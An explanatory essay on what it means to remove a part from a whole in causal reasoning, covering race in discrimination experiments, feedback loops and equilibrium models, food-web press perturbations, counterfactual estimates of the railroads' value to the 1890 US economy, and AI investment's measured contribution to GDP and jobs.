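Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, use the impossibility of a clean intervention to define constitution. For a set of parts to constitute a whole's behaviour, every cause of that behaviour must also change at least one part in the set by a separate route. The set must contain no superfluous members, and the pattern must hold however many further causes researchers examine. Heat and shaking can also make a mimosa fold, for example, so they too would have to change something in the relevant cells. A single cause that folded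 the leaves without changing any of those cells would show that the set was wrong. Researchers can never examine every possible cause, so repeated failures to separate the whole from its parts can make them more confident in the set but cannot prove it right.

Craver, Glennan and Povich take a different approach in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. They treat a system's behaviour as a link between an input and an output, and its components as whatever lies causally between them. For the mimosa, the touch would be the input and the folded leaf the output. An experimenter can intervene cleanly on the touch, because it does not consist of events in the plant's cells. Baumgartner and Casini argue that this turns the search for components into an ordinary search for intermediate causes and so abandons the distinction Craver wanted to draw. They also object that the new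 test can identify components but cannot rule anything out, since a component may fail it. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of the kidneys, which both help to regulate the concentration of the blood, though removing one may make no difference because the other compensates.

### Race as a cause

Researchers who study discrimination disagree about what race consists of, and the answer affects which experiments make sense. The mimosa doesn't raise this problem, because everyone agrees that its leaves are made of cells.

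The statistician Paul Holland held that race cannot be a cause, because nobody can change such an attribute without changing other characteristics of the person. He counted something as a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. Dong replies that this rule would also exclude mass and chemical composition, which have well-defined effects. Pearl also rejects the rule, insisting that race and gender have consequences whether or not anyone can manipulate them.

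Someone building a causal model can always include a variable for race and change its value, but doing so may establish little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model with one variable for whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard and another for whether it is warm-blooded. Setting the first variable to "kitten" sets the second to "warm-blooded", although we have no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a lizard into a kitten. Some philosophers are content to say that being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. Others would replace the claim with one about physiology, where it is clear what a change would involve.

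Dong's own doubt about race is that people disagree about what else would have to change with it. Probably no set of gene variants identifies a race, so even someone who thought race was biological would not know which genes to alter. If belonging to a racial group involves a particular upbringing, changing a girl's race means changing her upbringing. If race depends by definition on ancestry, changing her race means changing her ancestors' race too. That change would then be part of the intervention itself, so no experimenter could avoid it by being more careful.

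The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi defends race as a cause by imagining a society where two racial groups have the same education, work experience and other possible causes of wages. He argues that if one group is much less likely to get well-paid jobs, race is the only remaining cause. Dong grants that race might be a cause in that society but doubts that the conclusion carries over to ours. Racial groups in our society differ in many ways, and these differences are a large part of what makes race hard to define. Removing them gives a clear variable, but it may no longer be the one people wanted to study.

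Field experiments on hiring vary signals of race rather than trying to change anyone's race. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls.

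The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can carry out such experiments, but in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she objects to interpreting the result as the effect of race. Two applicants can be identical in everything except race only if race is something like a skin colour or a name, which can vary while all else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that these are only signs of race, and that the social relations and meanings attached to them make race a social category. If she is right, some of what researchers want to hold fixed is part of what they are trying to change.

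A common answer is that the experiments need a narrower target. In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed that researchers study the effect of perceived race, such as what an employer believes about an applicant's race on first reading a résumé. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger similarly argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can manipulate separately, much as a doctor can study HDL and LDL instead of total cholesterol.

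These answers give the hiring experiments a clear meaning. A researcher can cleanly change the name on a résumé. The name may also lead an employer to think the applicant grew up rich or poor, but that is an ordinary side effect, which researchers can investigate by trying other names. The experiment shows that employers treated equivalent résumés differently, but it does not measure the full effect of race on a person's career, which would include effects through her schooling and the neighbourhood she grew up in. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to anyone who reads the 50% as an estimate of that full effect. She also argues that deciding whether different treatment amounts to discrimination requires a moral judgement, which no experiment can supply.

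Better data would not always let us answer both questions. Dong considers the effect of a person's sex on which subject they study at college. The total effect might be well-defined and possible to estimate. The direct effect, with society's biases about sex held fixed, is harder to estimate because all the data come from a society where those biases are always present. Similarly, most of the data we can collect on modern forests and rivers come from a planet with people on it.

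### Removing a part from a whole

Suppose a household uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, including 1 for its tidying robot. Removing the robot cuts the total by 1 because the total no longer includes it. If the owner then starts using a vacuum cleaner that needs 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, the total falls by only 0.6. The fall of 1 is arithmetic, but the 0.4 is a causal effect of the robot's absence and can't be calculated from the electricity bill alone. The figure of 0.6 mixes the two. The same can happen when someone estimates AI's effect on economic output from AI investment, which is itself a component of GDP.

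Armstrong and Levinstein avoided part of this problem when they left the AI's own electricity consumption off their list of variables. Researchers can do the same in other cases by measuring outcomes that do not include the system they are removing. To measure humanity's influence, for example, they could use the number of wild elephants rather than the total weight of all mammals, which includes human bodies.

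This requires deciding where the system ends. If humanity means human bodies, then the loss of wheat fields is an effect of removing humanity. If humanity includes its crops, cattle and cities, the wheat fields disappear by definition, and only what happens to the land afterwards is an effect. Both boundaries are reasonable, but they attribute different changes to humanity even when the two comparisons end with the same empty planet. As with race, researchers could not determine which boundary to use by collecting more data.

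Baumgartner and Gebharter's proof concerns attempts to change a whole without separately changing its parts. It applies to instructions such as "reduce the biosphere's total mass and see what happens to the elephants". Anyone doing this has to choose which organisms to remove, and the elephants may be among them. The proof does not show that removing humanity is impossible, because humanity is a part of the biosphere.

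Even a clean removal may not reveal what a part was doing, because another part can compensate, as one kidney does when the other is removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how geneticists handle a backup gene that becomes active when they disable the main one. They hold the backup inactive while switching the main gene on and off, which reveals what the main gene contributes. If they leave the backup free to respond, they learn how much the organism would lose without the main gene, which may be nothing. An ecologist can similarly keep a likely replacement species out of her plots, but she has to know in advance which species would take over.

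## Feedback: when the rest of the world settles into a new state

When a backup gene takes over from a disabled one, the adjustment ends after a single step, but in an economy or an ecosystem, adjustments can feed back on one another. The price of bread, for example, affects how much people buy, which in turn affects the price. Anyone who changes one part of such a system must wait for the other parts to adjust to it and to one another. Even a perfectly precise change may have several possible outcomes, or no settled outcome.

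### A two-variable loop

A smithy makes x crates of tools a day, and a mine digs y tonnes of ore. The smiths can make one crate from scrap iron and another half crate from each tonne of ore. The miners can dig one tonne with their bare hands and another half tonne with each crate of tools. In equations:

x = 0.5y + 1

y = 0.5x + 1

The outputs settle at x = y = 2, the only values that satisfy both equations. How much of the mine's 2 tonnes is due to the smithy depends on how we take the smithy out.

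| What happens to the smithy | Tools (x) | Ore (y) | Ore credited to the smithy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It closes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It stays open but uses only scrap | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| It makes 2 crates a day whatever the mine does | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In each case we replace the smithy's equation with a fixed number and leave the mine's equation alone, so all three are ideal interventions. Closing the smithy shows how much all its tools contribute to the mine. Restricting it to scrap shows only what its use of the mine's ore adds. Holding it at 2 crates stops it from responding to the mine, which makes no difference until something else changes, such as a flood in the mine.

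The three answers move further apart as the loop gets stronger. If both coefficients rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the outputs settle at 10 and the credits are 9, 8.1 and 0. If both rise to 1, no values satisfy the equations, and the outputs grow forever. If both rise to 2, the equations have the solution x = y = −1, but a smithy cannot make a negative number of crates. In practice, output would grow until the iron or the workers ran out.

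### No solution, or several

A loop like this does not require an effect to come before its cause. If each day's output had its own variable, Monday's ore would affect Tuesday's tools, which would affect Wednesday's ore, and the causal graph would contain no loop. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) points out that loops can appear when a modeller describes only the settled state of such a process.

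*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) describes two ways to connect the settled state to the process behind it. One is to treat the equations as rules for calculating the next values from the current ones, and apply them repeatedly until the values stop changing. The other is to start from differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change, and look for the values at which every rate is zero.

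A model without loops always has exactly one solution, and it still has exactly one after any intervention that sets some of its variables. Bongers and colleagues show that a model with loops may have one solution before an intervention and none, or several, afterwards. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example with three variables. Without its random disturbances, it reads:

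u = v

v = u + w

w = −u

The only solution is zero for all three. If someone sets w to 1, the first equation requires u and v to be equal and the second requires v to be larger by 1, so there is no solution. If she then sets v to 1 as well, there is a solution again, with u equal to 1. Removing w would more naturally mean setting it to 0, and in that case any pair of equal values for u and v is a solution. (With the random disturbances included, setting w to 0 leaves no solution unless they happen to cancel.)

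An intervention can be possible even when the equations have no solution. Suppose each variable moves toward the value its equation gives, at a rate equal to the remaining gap. While w is free to respond, the system returns to zero after any temporary disturbance. If w is stuck at 1, the sum of u and v rises by one unit per unit of time indefinitely. If w is stuck at 0, the sum stays constant, and u and v both settle at the average of their values when w stopped responding. Removing w at a different time could therefore lead to a different settled state.

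Bongers and colleagues identify a class of models with loops, which they call simple, where these problems cannot arise. In a simple model, every group of variables has exactly one solution once all the other variables are fixed. The smithy and the mine form a simple model, so each row of the table has a single answer, although the model does not determine which row counts as removing the smithy. For one particular removal, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that the rest of the world has exactly one solution once the removed system's variables are fixed. Checking even this condition would require equations for the rest of the world.

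### Settled states that depend on history

Two identical tanks are joined by a pipe at the bottom, with water to a depth of A in one and B in the other. Water flows from the fuller tank to the emptier one until the depths are equal. If A and B add up to 10 at the start, both tanks settle at 5. If someone uses a tap and an overflow to hold either depth at 3, the other settles at 3 too.

No pair of structural equations gives all three results. Only A = B and B = A get the two interventions right, but any equal depths satisfy those equations, so they do not give 5. Replacing the first equation with A = 10 − B does give 5, but then holding B at 3 would make A equal 7, as if the water lost from one tank had run into the other.

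Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij showed that structural models cannot in general represent settled states that depend on starting conditions. They proposed causal constraints models, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For the tanks, A = B holds unless someone controls both depths, and A + B = 10 holds only while nobody controls either. The models can also represent a physical law that holds under every intervention.

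This solves the problem for the tanks because we know how water behaves. To model the removal of a more complicated system this way, the modeller has to know in advance which regularities would survive the removal, and that is often what she wanted to find out.

### Intervening before or after a system settles

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, proved that two procedures can lead to different causal graphs. In the first, which is common practice, a researcher lets a system settle, builds a causal model of the settled state and then intervenes on the model. In the second, she intervenes on the moving system and then lets it settle, which is what happens when someone intervenes on a real system.

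Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, explains the result using a gas in a cylinder. A piston with a weight on top closes the cylinder, and a heat bath keeps the gas at a chosen temperature. Pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey PV = kT, where k is a constant. If the weight produces a pressure of 2 and kT is 6, the volume is 3. Doubling the absolute temperature makes the piston rise until the volume is 6, and the pressure returns to 2. In a model of the settled state, the weight determines the pressure, and pressure and temperature together determine the volume.

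Now suppose the engineer pins the piston at a volume of 3 before doubling the temperature. She represents this in the model of the settled state by replacing the equation for volume with V = 3 and leaving the others alone. The model then gives a pressure of 2, because the weight has not changed, but the actual pressure would be 4. The pressure matched the weight only because the piston was free to move until the two forces balanced. Pinning it breaks that feedback loop, so the equation for pressure no longer holds and modularity fails.

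Dash also identified cases in which an intervention leaves the system with no settled state. If something held the upward force on the piston slightly above the downward force, the piston would keep accelerating until it left the cylinder.

These problems matter to anyone who learns about a system by recording it in its usual state. In simulations, Dash found that causal models inferred from settled data did not support correct reasoning about interventions when the order of intervening and settling mattered. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) addresses the further difficulty that unmeasured factors may affect several variables in such data at once.

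Weinberger accepts Dash's mathematics but denies that it discredits models of settled states. He distinguishes a shock, which disturbs a variable once, from a clamp, which holds it fixed indefinitely. If the smithy closes for one day, the mine's output falls to 1. When the smithy reopens, it makes 1.5 crates, the miners then dig 1.75 tonnes, and the gap from the settled level of 2 halves at every step until the effect of the closure disappears. If the smithy closes for good, the mine's output stays at 1. Pinning the piston is a clamp, so we should expect it to produce a different settled state.

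The model for the free piston gives wrong answers about inserting the pin, but Weinberger points out that the model for the pinned piston cannot represent what happens when someone pulls the pin out, an action he calls "letting go". He argues that there is no good reason to favour a model that handles one action over a model that handles the other. This seems right, but it does not help a researcher who has only the model for the free piston because, as Weinberger acknowledges, nothing in that model indicates which variables she must leave alone.

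### Variables that nobody can set separately

Pearl's framework assumes that each variable has its own intervention. Heckerman and Shachter show in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that this is not always possible. Their example is also a gas in a cylinder with a movable top, but insulated so that no heat gets in or out. An experimenter can set the pressure by putting weights on the top, or set the volume by fixing the top in place, but cannot choose both, because in an insulated cylinder each volume comes with a particular pressure.

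Heckerman and Shachter conclude that a claim about causes should name the decisions it assumes. Pressure causes volume if the decision is which weight to use, and volume causes pressure if it is where to fix the top. The equipment limits which combinations of pressure and volume are possible, since an engineer who could also heat the gas could produce any of them. By contrast, no equipment would let a doctor set total cholesterol separately from HDL and LDL.

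Some descriptions of a world without a system combine conditions that cannot last together. For example, the Earth could have today's human population without agriculture for a few weeks. After that, either people would find another source of food or the population would fall. A researcher can stipulate both conditions, but she will not find a settled state that meets them.

### Food webs

Ecologists face these difficulties when they ask what would happen if a species became rarer. In a press perturbation, they keep adding or removing individuals of one species and watch how the others respond. In 1988, the ecologist Peter Yodzis tested how well anyone could predict the long-run results. He took food webs that other ecologists had described, assigned random but plausible strengths to the links between species, and calculated how each web would eventually respond. When he knew the strengths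 only to within a factor of ten, he often could not tell whether a species would increase or decrease, and he could not reliably identify which interactions would have the largest effects.

Even the direction of the long-run effect can be uncertain, as an invented example shows. Foxes on an island eat enough rabbits and voles to keep the number of rabbits down by 100 and the number of voles down by 200. If the foxes disappear, rabbits gain 100 from no longer being eaten, but there are eventually 200 more voles, each of which eats enough grass to reduce the number of rabbits by c. Ignoring any effect of rabbits on voles, the long-run change in the number of rabbits is 100 − 200c, which is a gain of 80 if c is 0.1 and a loss of 100 if c is 1. An ecologist who knows exactly what each animal eats, but knows only that c is between those values, can't tell whether removing the foxes would lead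 to more rabbits or fewer.

Repeating the experiment on several islands might not help. If c were 0.1 on half of them and 1 on the other half, the average change would be a loss of 10 rabbits. She might conclude that removing foxes has almost no effect on rabbits, even though it has a large effect on every island.

Each of Yodzis's simulated webs gave a definite answer, whereas the equations for the tanks' settled state had many solutions. His indeterminacy arose because ecologists did not know which web they had, and better measurements could reduce that uncertainty. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, therefore urged ecologists to work out the possible strengths of each interaction and how likely each strength is.

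Ecologists have also disagreed about how much they can learn without measuring how strongly species interact. Berlow, Cohen and Kokkoris (2004) describe a long-standing view that a diagram of who eats whom reveals little about what happens when one species is disturbed. Jeffrey Dambacher, Hiram Li and Philippe Rossignol had argued in *Ecology* (2002) that the diagram can at least show which predictions to trust. They counted the routes by which one species affects another. A prediction is fairly safe if nearly all the routes push in the same direction, but not if they are evenly split. On the island, foxes affect voles by one route, so the voles should increase. They affect rabbits by two opposing routes, so the diagram doesn't show whether rabbits will increase or decrease.

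Even when the direction of an effect is uncertain, a calculation can show which is more likely. In 1998, Yodzis studied a proposal to cull fur seals off south-western Africa so that fishing boats could catch more fish. The seals eat valuable fish, but they also eat some of the predators of those fish. He found that a cull was more likely to reduce the total catch than to increase it.

### Short-run and long-run removal

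Yodzis also warned that short-term observations are a poor guide to the long-run effects of a press perturbation. On the island, rabbits might increase in the first months after the foxes disappeared whatever the value of c, because voles take time to multiply.

In some systems, the short-run and long-run effects fall on different variables. Suppose water runs into a bath at 10 litres a minute and drains out at the same rate, so the depth stays at 20 centimetres. Suppose also that the outflow is proportional to both the depth and the size of the drain. If someone blocks half the drain, the outflow drops at once to 5 litres a minute, while the depth is still 20 centimetres. The water then rises to 40 centimetres, which brings the outflow back to 10 litres a minute and leaves only the depth changed.

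Dash found four correct causal graphs for a filling bathtub, each at a different time scale, and recovered each in turn by changing the time step in a simulation. In Weinberger's example, turning on an oven may warm a room after five minutes but have no effect on its temperature after an hour, because the thermostat has turned the heating down. Both answers are correct because the temperature after five minutes and the temperature after an hour are different variables.

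A system's long-run effect, once everything has settled, can be a poor measure of its influence. A forest may take centuries to adjust to a change, and by then the climate may have changed for other reasons. The long-run effect also leaves out much of what people care about. For example, a week-long power cut may have almost no effect on a city ten years later, but it matters a great deal to patients in hospital that week.

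The time horizon can even reverse the direction of an effect. Before the kangaroo rat study, James Brown worked with Diane Davidson and Richard Inouye on plots in the Sonoran Desert from which they kept out all rodents. Rodents and ants both eat seeds there, so the ants had lost a competitor, and the number of ant colonies rose at first. After about two years it began to fall. Rodents prefer large seeds, so in their absence large-seeded plants had spread and were crowding out the small-seeded plants whose seeds the ants collect.

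## Removing a technology from an economy: railroads and AI

Ecologists can fence rodents out of a plot and count ants for years, but economists can't remove a technology from a national economy, so they have to calculate what would have happened without it. Their longest-running attempt concerns the American railroads, which many historians in the 1950s thought indispensable to the country's growth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that the United States of 1890 would have lost 2.7% of its gross national product (GNP) without them, while a more recent estimate for the same year is 26.7%.

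### Boats and wagons

Fogel (1962) had already set out his method in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*. He took the wheat, corn, beef and pork that went from Midwestern collecting points such as Chicago to cities in the East and South, and asked how much more it would have cost to move them between the same cities without trains. He called this extra cost the social saving.

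Fogel estimated that if wagons had been the only alternative to railroads, the social saving would have been about $4 billion, more than a third of GNP. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. About 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn were shipped, and Fogel assumed an average distance of 900 miles, which gives roughly $2.9 billion. Livestock and the upkeep of roads made up the rest.

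But all eleven collecting points and 39 of the 43 main destinations were on navigable water, counting seven destinations on waterways that had fallen out of use because of the railroads. Per ton-mile, sending wheat from Chicago to New York by water cost about a quarter as much as by rail. Boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for five months of the year, so trains were still slightly cheaper overall on most journeys. In the 1964 book, Fogel put the social saving on these long journeys at about 0.6% of GNP.

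Fogel knew that holding the shipments fixed exaggerated the loss. Without trains, the East could have grown more of its own wheat, and some farmers could have taken up other work. The exaggeration helped his argument, because if even an inflated figure was small, the railroads could not have been indispensable.

The journey from the farm to the collecting point mattered more, since many farms were far from water. Fogel calculated that with wagons alone, farming would have been unprofitable more than about forty miles from a navigable waterway. According to National Review, 76% of the farmland of 1890 lay within that distance. He treated the rest as abandoned and added its lost value to the extra cost of wagon haulage elsewhere. The sum was about 2.1% of GNP, which brought the total loss to 2.7%. He also planned about 5,000 miles of canals that Americans could have dug to reduce the loss,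 and suggested that they might have developed the combustion engine sooner.

Fogel's counterfactual removes the trains but keeps the people, cities, trade and boat fares of 1890. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* reports the economist Thomas Holmes's objection that Fogel assumed water transport would have been competitive without railroads. Boat owners in 1890 had to compete with trains, and without them some might have charged more. If so, modularity fails, because removing the railroads would change how boat owners set their fares.

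### Market access and land values

Comparing counties with a railroad to counties without one does not avoid the need for such assumptions, because a new line also affects counties it never enters. Producers there may find it easier to reach customers, or they may face distant competitors for customers who used to have no one else to buy from.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, therefore measured each county's market access, which depends on the whole transport network. In its simplest form, it is

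market access of a county = the sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (cost of trading with that county)^θ

where θ is a positive number that determines how quickly trade falls as its cost rises. If θ were 2, halving the cost of reaching a city would increase market access as much as quadrupling the city's population.

Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how the value of a county's farmland varied with its market access, then recalculated market access for 1890 with the railroads removed from the network. By their estimate, the total value of American farmland would have fallen by 60%, and neither new canals nor better country roads would have prevented much of the fall. This is equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2% of GNP.

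Donaldson and Hornbeck's result is close to Fogel's, but they imagined a very different country. Fogel assumed that everyone stayed where they were and paid more for transport. Donaldson and Hornbeck kept workers' living standards fixed and let the population adjust, and it fell by 58.4%. Workers who would have been worse off lived somewhere else instead, so the whole loss fell on the land, which could not move.

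### Output worth more than its inputs

Both estimates assume that a business's inputs add no more value to its products than they cost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) tested this in *Growth Off the Rails* using manufacturing census records. On average, a county's manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. The rest could reflect high prices charged by firms with few competitors, or difficulty borrowing to expand.

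Suppose a mill buys $80 of inputs and sells the flour for $100. If the mill closes because it has no railroad, and its inputs are worth only $80 elsewhere, the country loses $20 in addition to any increase in transport costs. Fogel's method leaves out this $20. His figure is therefore not necessarily an overestimate, because worthwhile businesses can also shrink as the economy adjusts.

The estimated loss from removing the railroads depends on how many people remain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg first held the total population at its 1890 level. In their model, people crowded into areas with good water transport, and the total value of output minus the cost of inputs fell by 5.5% of GDP. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for transport gives 8.2%, about three times his estimate. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg instead held workers' living standards fixed, as Donaldson and Hornbeck had done, the population was 66%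 lower and the loss was 26.7% of GDP, or about $3.2 billion a year.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Free to adjust | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Long-distance shipments and population | Means of transport, use of remote farmland | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Workers' living standards | Population, trade and land values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, first version | Total population | Where people live and work, living standards | 5.5%, plus transport costs |
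| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, second version | Workers' living standards | Total population, where people live and work | 26.7%, plus transport costs |

The jump from 3.2% to 26.7% comes mainly from the gap between what inputs cost and what they produce. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, the annual loss from lower land values is 3.5% of GNP, almost the same as Donaldson and Hornbeck found. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's additional loss disappears if they set all the gaps to zero, and is 16.5% if they assume gaps only in manufacturing.

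The difference between 5.5% and 26.7% comes from the treatment of population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 99% confidence interval for the larger figure, 24.67% to 26.87%, spans about two percentage points, while changing what they hold fixed moves the estimate by 21 points. The interval reflects uncertainty about the gaps in each county and industry. More census records could narrow it but would not help anyone choose between the two removals.

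Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth probably lies between these extremes. For example, without its foreign-born residents and the white children born there to foreign-born parents, the country's population would have been 33% lower. The loss would then have been 14%, and workers' living standards would have fallen by 22%.

In the version with the largest figure, the average worker's living standards do not change, and many people who would have lived in the United States live elsewhere. With the population fixed, the economic loss is much smaller, but workers' living standards fall by 32.7%. Someone asking how much the railroads mattered to American workers might therefore be more interested in the version with the smaller economic loss.

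### What may stay fixed

In *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947), the philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in a much simpler case, a dry match that nobody has struck. We say that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, because we hold fixed the fact that it was dry. But it is also a fact that the match did not light. If we hold that fixed instead, we get the absurd result that the match would not have been dry if someone had struck it.

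Goodman proposed that we may hold fixed only facts that would still be true if the supposition were true, which he called cotenable with the supposition. As he recognised, this is circular, because we need one counterfactual to decide which facts we may use to evaluate another. For example, to decide whether Fogel could hold the wheat shipments of 1890 fixed, we would have to know whether farmers would have sent the same wheat to the same cities without railroads.

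According to David Lewis, a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. The philosopher Julian Reiss discusses this approach in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* and repeats an example Lewis borrowed from Peter Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, perhaps there would have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help.

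Lewis preferred the first answer. On his standard reading, we keep the past as it was and imagine a small "miracle", a local break in the laws of nature that makes Jim ask. This works well for a single request but less well for railroads, because the United States had more than 160,000 miles of them in 1890 and no small miracle would remove them all.

Lewis ranks possible worlds first by how well they avoid large, widespread miracles and second by how long they match actual history. This ranking favours a small miracle early in the century, perhaps one that stops an engineer from finishing a locomotive. But the country's later history would then differ, so we could not assume the same shipments in 1890. There might even be railroads anyway, since someone else could build a locomotive a few years later.

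Historians usually want to know how the supposed change could have come about. Reiss describes how Yuen Foong Khong studied whether Britain could have stood up to Hitler in 1938. Khong looked for firmer politicians who might have replaced Neville Chamberlain, rather than just imagining Chamberlain behaving differently, and found three, including Winston Churchill. A world with no railroads in 1890 would have difficulty passing this test, because it is hard to find a plausible course of events that stops everyone from building them.

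Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated the loss in 1890 if the network had stopped growing at various earlier dates, again with living standards fixed. The loss is 2.6% with only the railroads of 1880, 9.9% with those of 1870, 15.6% with those of 1860 and 22.3% with those of 1850. Keeping the whole network but doubling its rates gives a loss of 8.7%. These scenarios address narrower questions than removal does, but they are easier to imagine because they don't require describing a century without trains.

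### Elster's objection

The philosopher Jon Elster objected to Fogel's approach in *Logic and Society* (1978). To know whether Americans without railroads would have developed the combustion engine sooner, we need a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory good enough to answer that question might also imply that somebody was bound to invent the railroad, which would rule out a world without railroads. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, quotes Elster's conclusion that a theory has to be weak enough to allow the supposition and strong enough for us to work out what follows from it.

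Fogel can avoid much of the objection by leaving out the combustion engine. His figure of 2.7% uses only boats, wagons and waterways that already existed, so it requires no theory of invention. But it assumes that Americans would have spent decades without trains and developed nothing to replace them.

Another reply is that an intervention overrides whatever would have produced the railroads, so it does not matter whether they were inevitable. This seems right if railroads have their own equation in the model. But the demand for cheap haulage that produced railroads might also have produced steam-driven road wagons. A modeller who deletes the railroads must decide whether to allow the wagons, and "no railroads" does not specify which. Elster's argument therefore shows that a better theory of invention could make the ambiguity more obvious, though not that the removal is impossible.

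Lebow, a political scientist, rejects the demand that a supposition come from a theory. He points out that epidemiologists assign arbitrary values to the infectiousness of HIV to find out which measures would limit its spread. He answers the first half of Elster's condition this way but not the second, because epidemiologists have reliable equations for how a disease spreads, and we have nothing as good for the growth of an economy.

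Lebow is sceptical of "surgical" changes that leave everything else alone. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But the same aggressiveness might have led him to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961, and then the missiles would not have been there. Lebow also warns about long chains of reasoning. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of being right.

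The economic historian Stanley Engerman replied to Elster in *Counterfactuals and the New Economic History* (1980). He saw little disagreement in principle between Elster and the economic historians, and argued that many of the disputes were about facts and magnitudes. The later railroad estimates partly support him. They changed greatly with the answer to a factual question, whether a dollar of inputs produced more than a dollar of output in 1890. How many immigrants would have stayed away is also a factual question, though much harder to answer. But whether to allow steam wagons or count a smaller population as a loss depends on what the person asking wants to know.

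### Growth without AI investment

Estimates of the American economy without AI face these choices too, and many begin with a subtraction. In September 2025, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Excluding those categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. News reports often presented this figure as the growth the country would have had without AI or its data centres.

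Furman warned against that reading. He expected that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, helping other parts of the economy grow. He guessed, very roughly, that this growth might have replaced about half of what the boom contributed. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in those six months, so the investment contributed about 1.5 percentage points. If other growth had replaced half of that, the economy would have grown by a little over 0.8% a year instead of 0.1%.

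The lower interest rates and cheaper electricity correspond to Fogel's canals, since the economy could have used them instead. For his first figure, Furman removed the investment and let nothing replace it. His categories also go beyond AI to include ordinary office computers and business software, but they leave out data-centre buildings.

When AI investment is deleted from GDP, part of the fall follows from how GDP is defined. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A new data centre counts as investment, so the work of building it raises GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

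Imports complicate the subtraction. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, with $60 million going to chips made in Taiwan and $40 million to American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Someone who subtracts the full $100 million from GDP without adjusting for the imports overstates the data centre's contribution by $60 million.

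Accounting for imports can completely change the estimate of AI's contribution to growth. In early 2026, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, largely because so much of the equipment was imported. Producing an imported chip adds to the GDP of the country where it is made, such as Taiwan or South Korea. Hatzius's estimate differs from Furman's because Furman reported how much certain kinds of investment grew, while Hatzius also subtracted the imports that came with them.

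Even after correcting for imports, the estimate measures the direct contribution of building AI systems but captures little of the effect of using them, so it does not describe an economy without AI. If a law firm uses AI to handle more cases, the extra income is counted under legal services and stays in the total when data centres are subtracted. The amount invested may also be a poor guide to what users gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroad companies received only 7% of the annual social return on the capital invested in railroads, and there is no general reason for AI companies to receive a particular share of the social return on investment in AI.

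### Jobs compared with a trend

Employment figures use several comparison worlds, often without describing them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above trend.

Subtracting one figure from the other does not show that AI created 111,000 jobs, because the first adds up layoffs over three and a half years, while the second compares the number of jobs with a trend. Some of the laid-off workers will also have found new jobs. The layoff count relies on what companies say, and a company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It also leaves out workers whom companies would have hired if they had not bought AI. The construction figure assumes that employment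 would have followed its trend without AI, but some of those builders might have built houses instead.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *Axios*'s *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic trend. This gap is about seven times Goldman's count of layoffs. The report attributed it to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which could explain the difference, and named AI as a possible cause.

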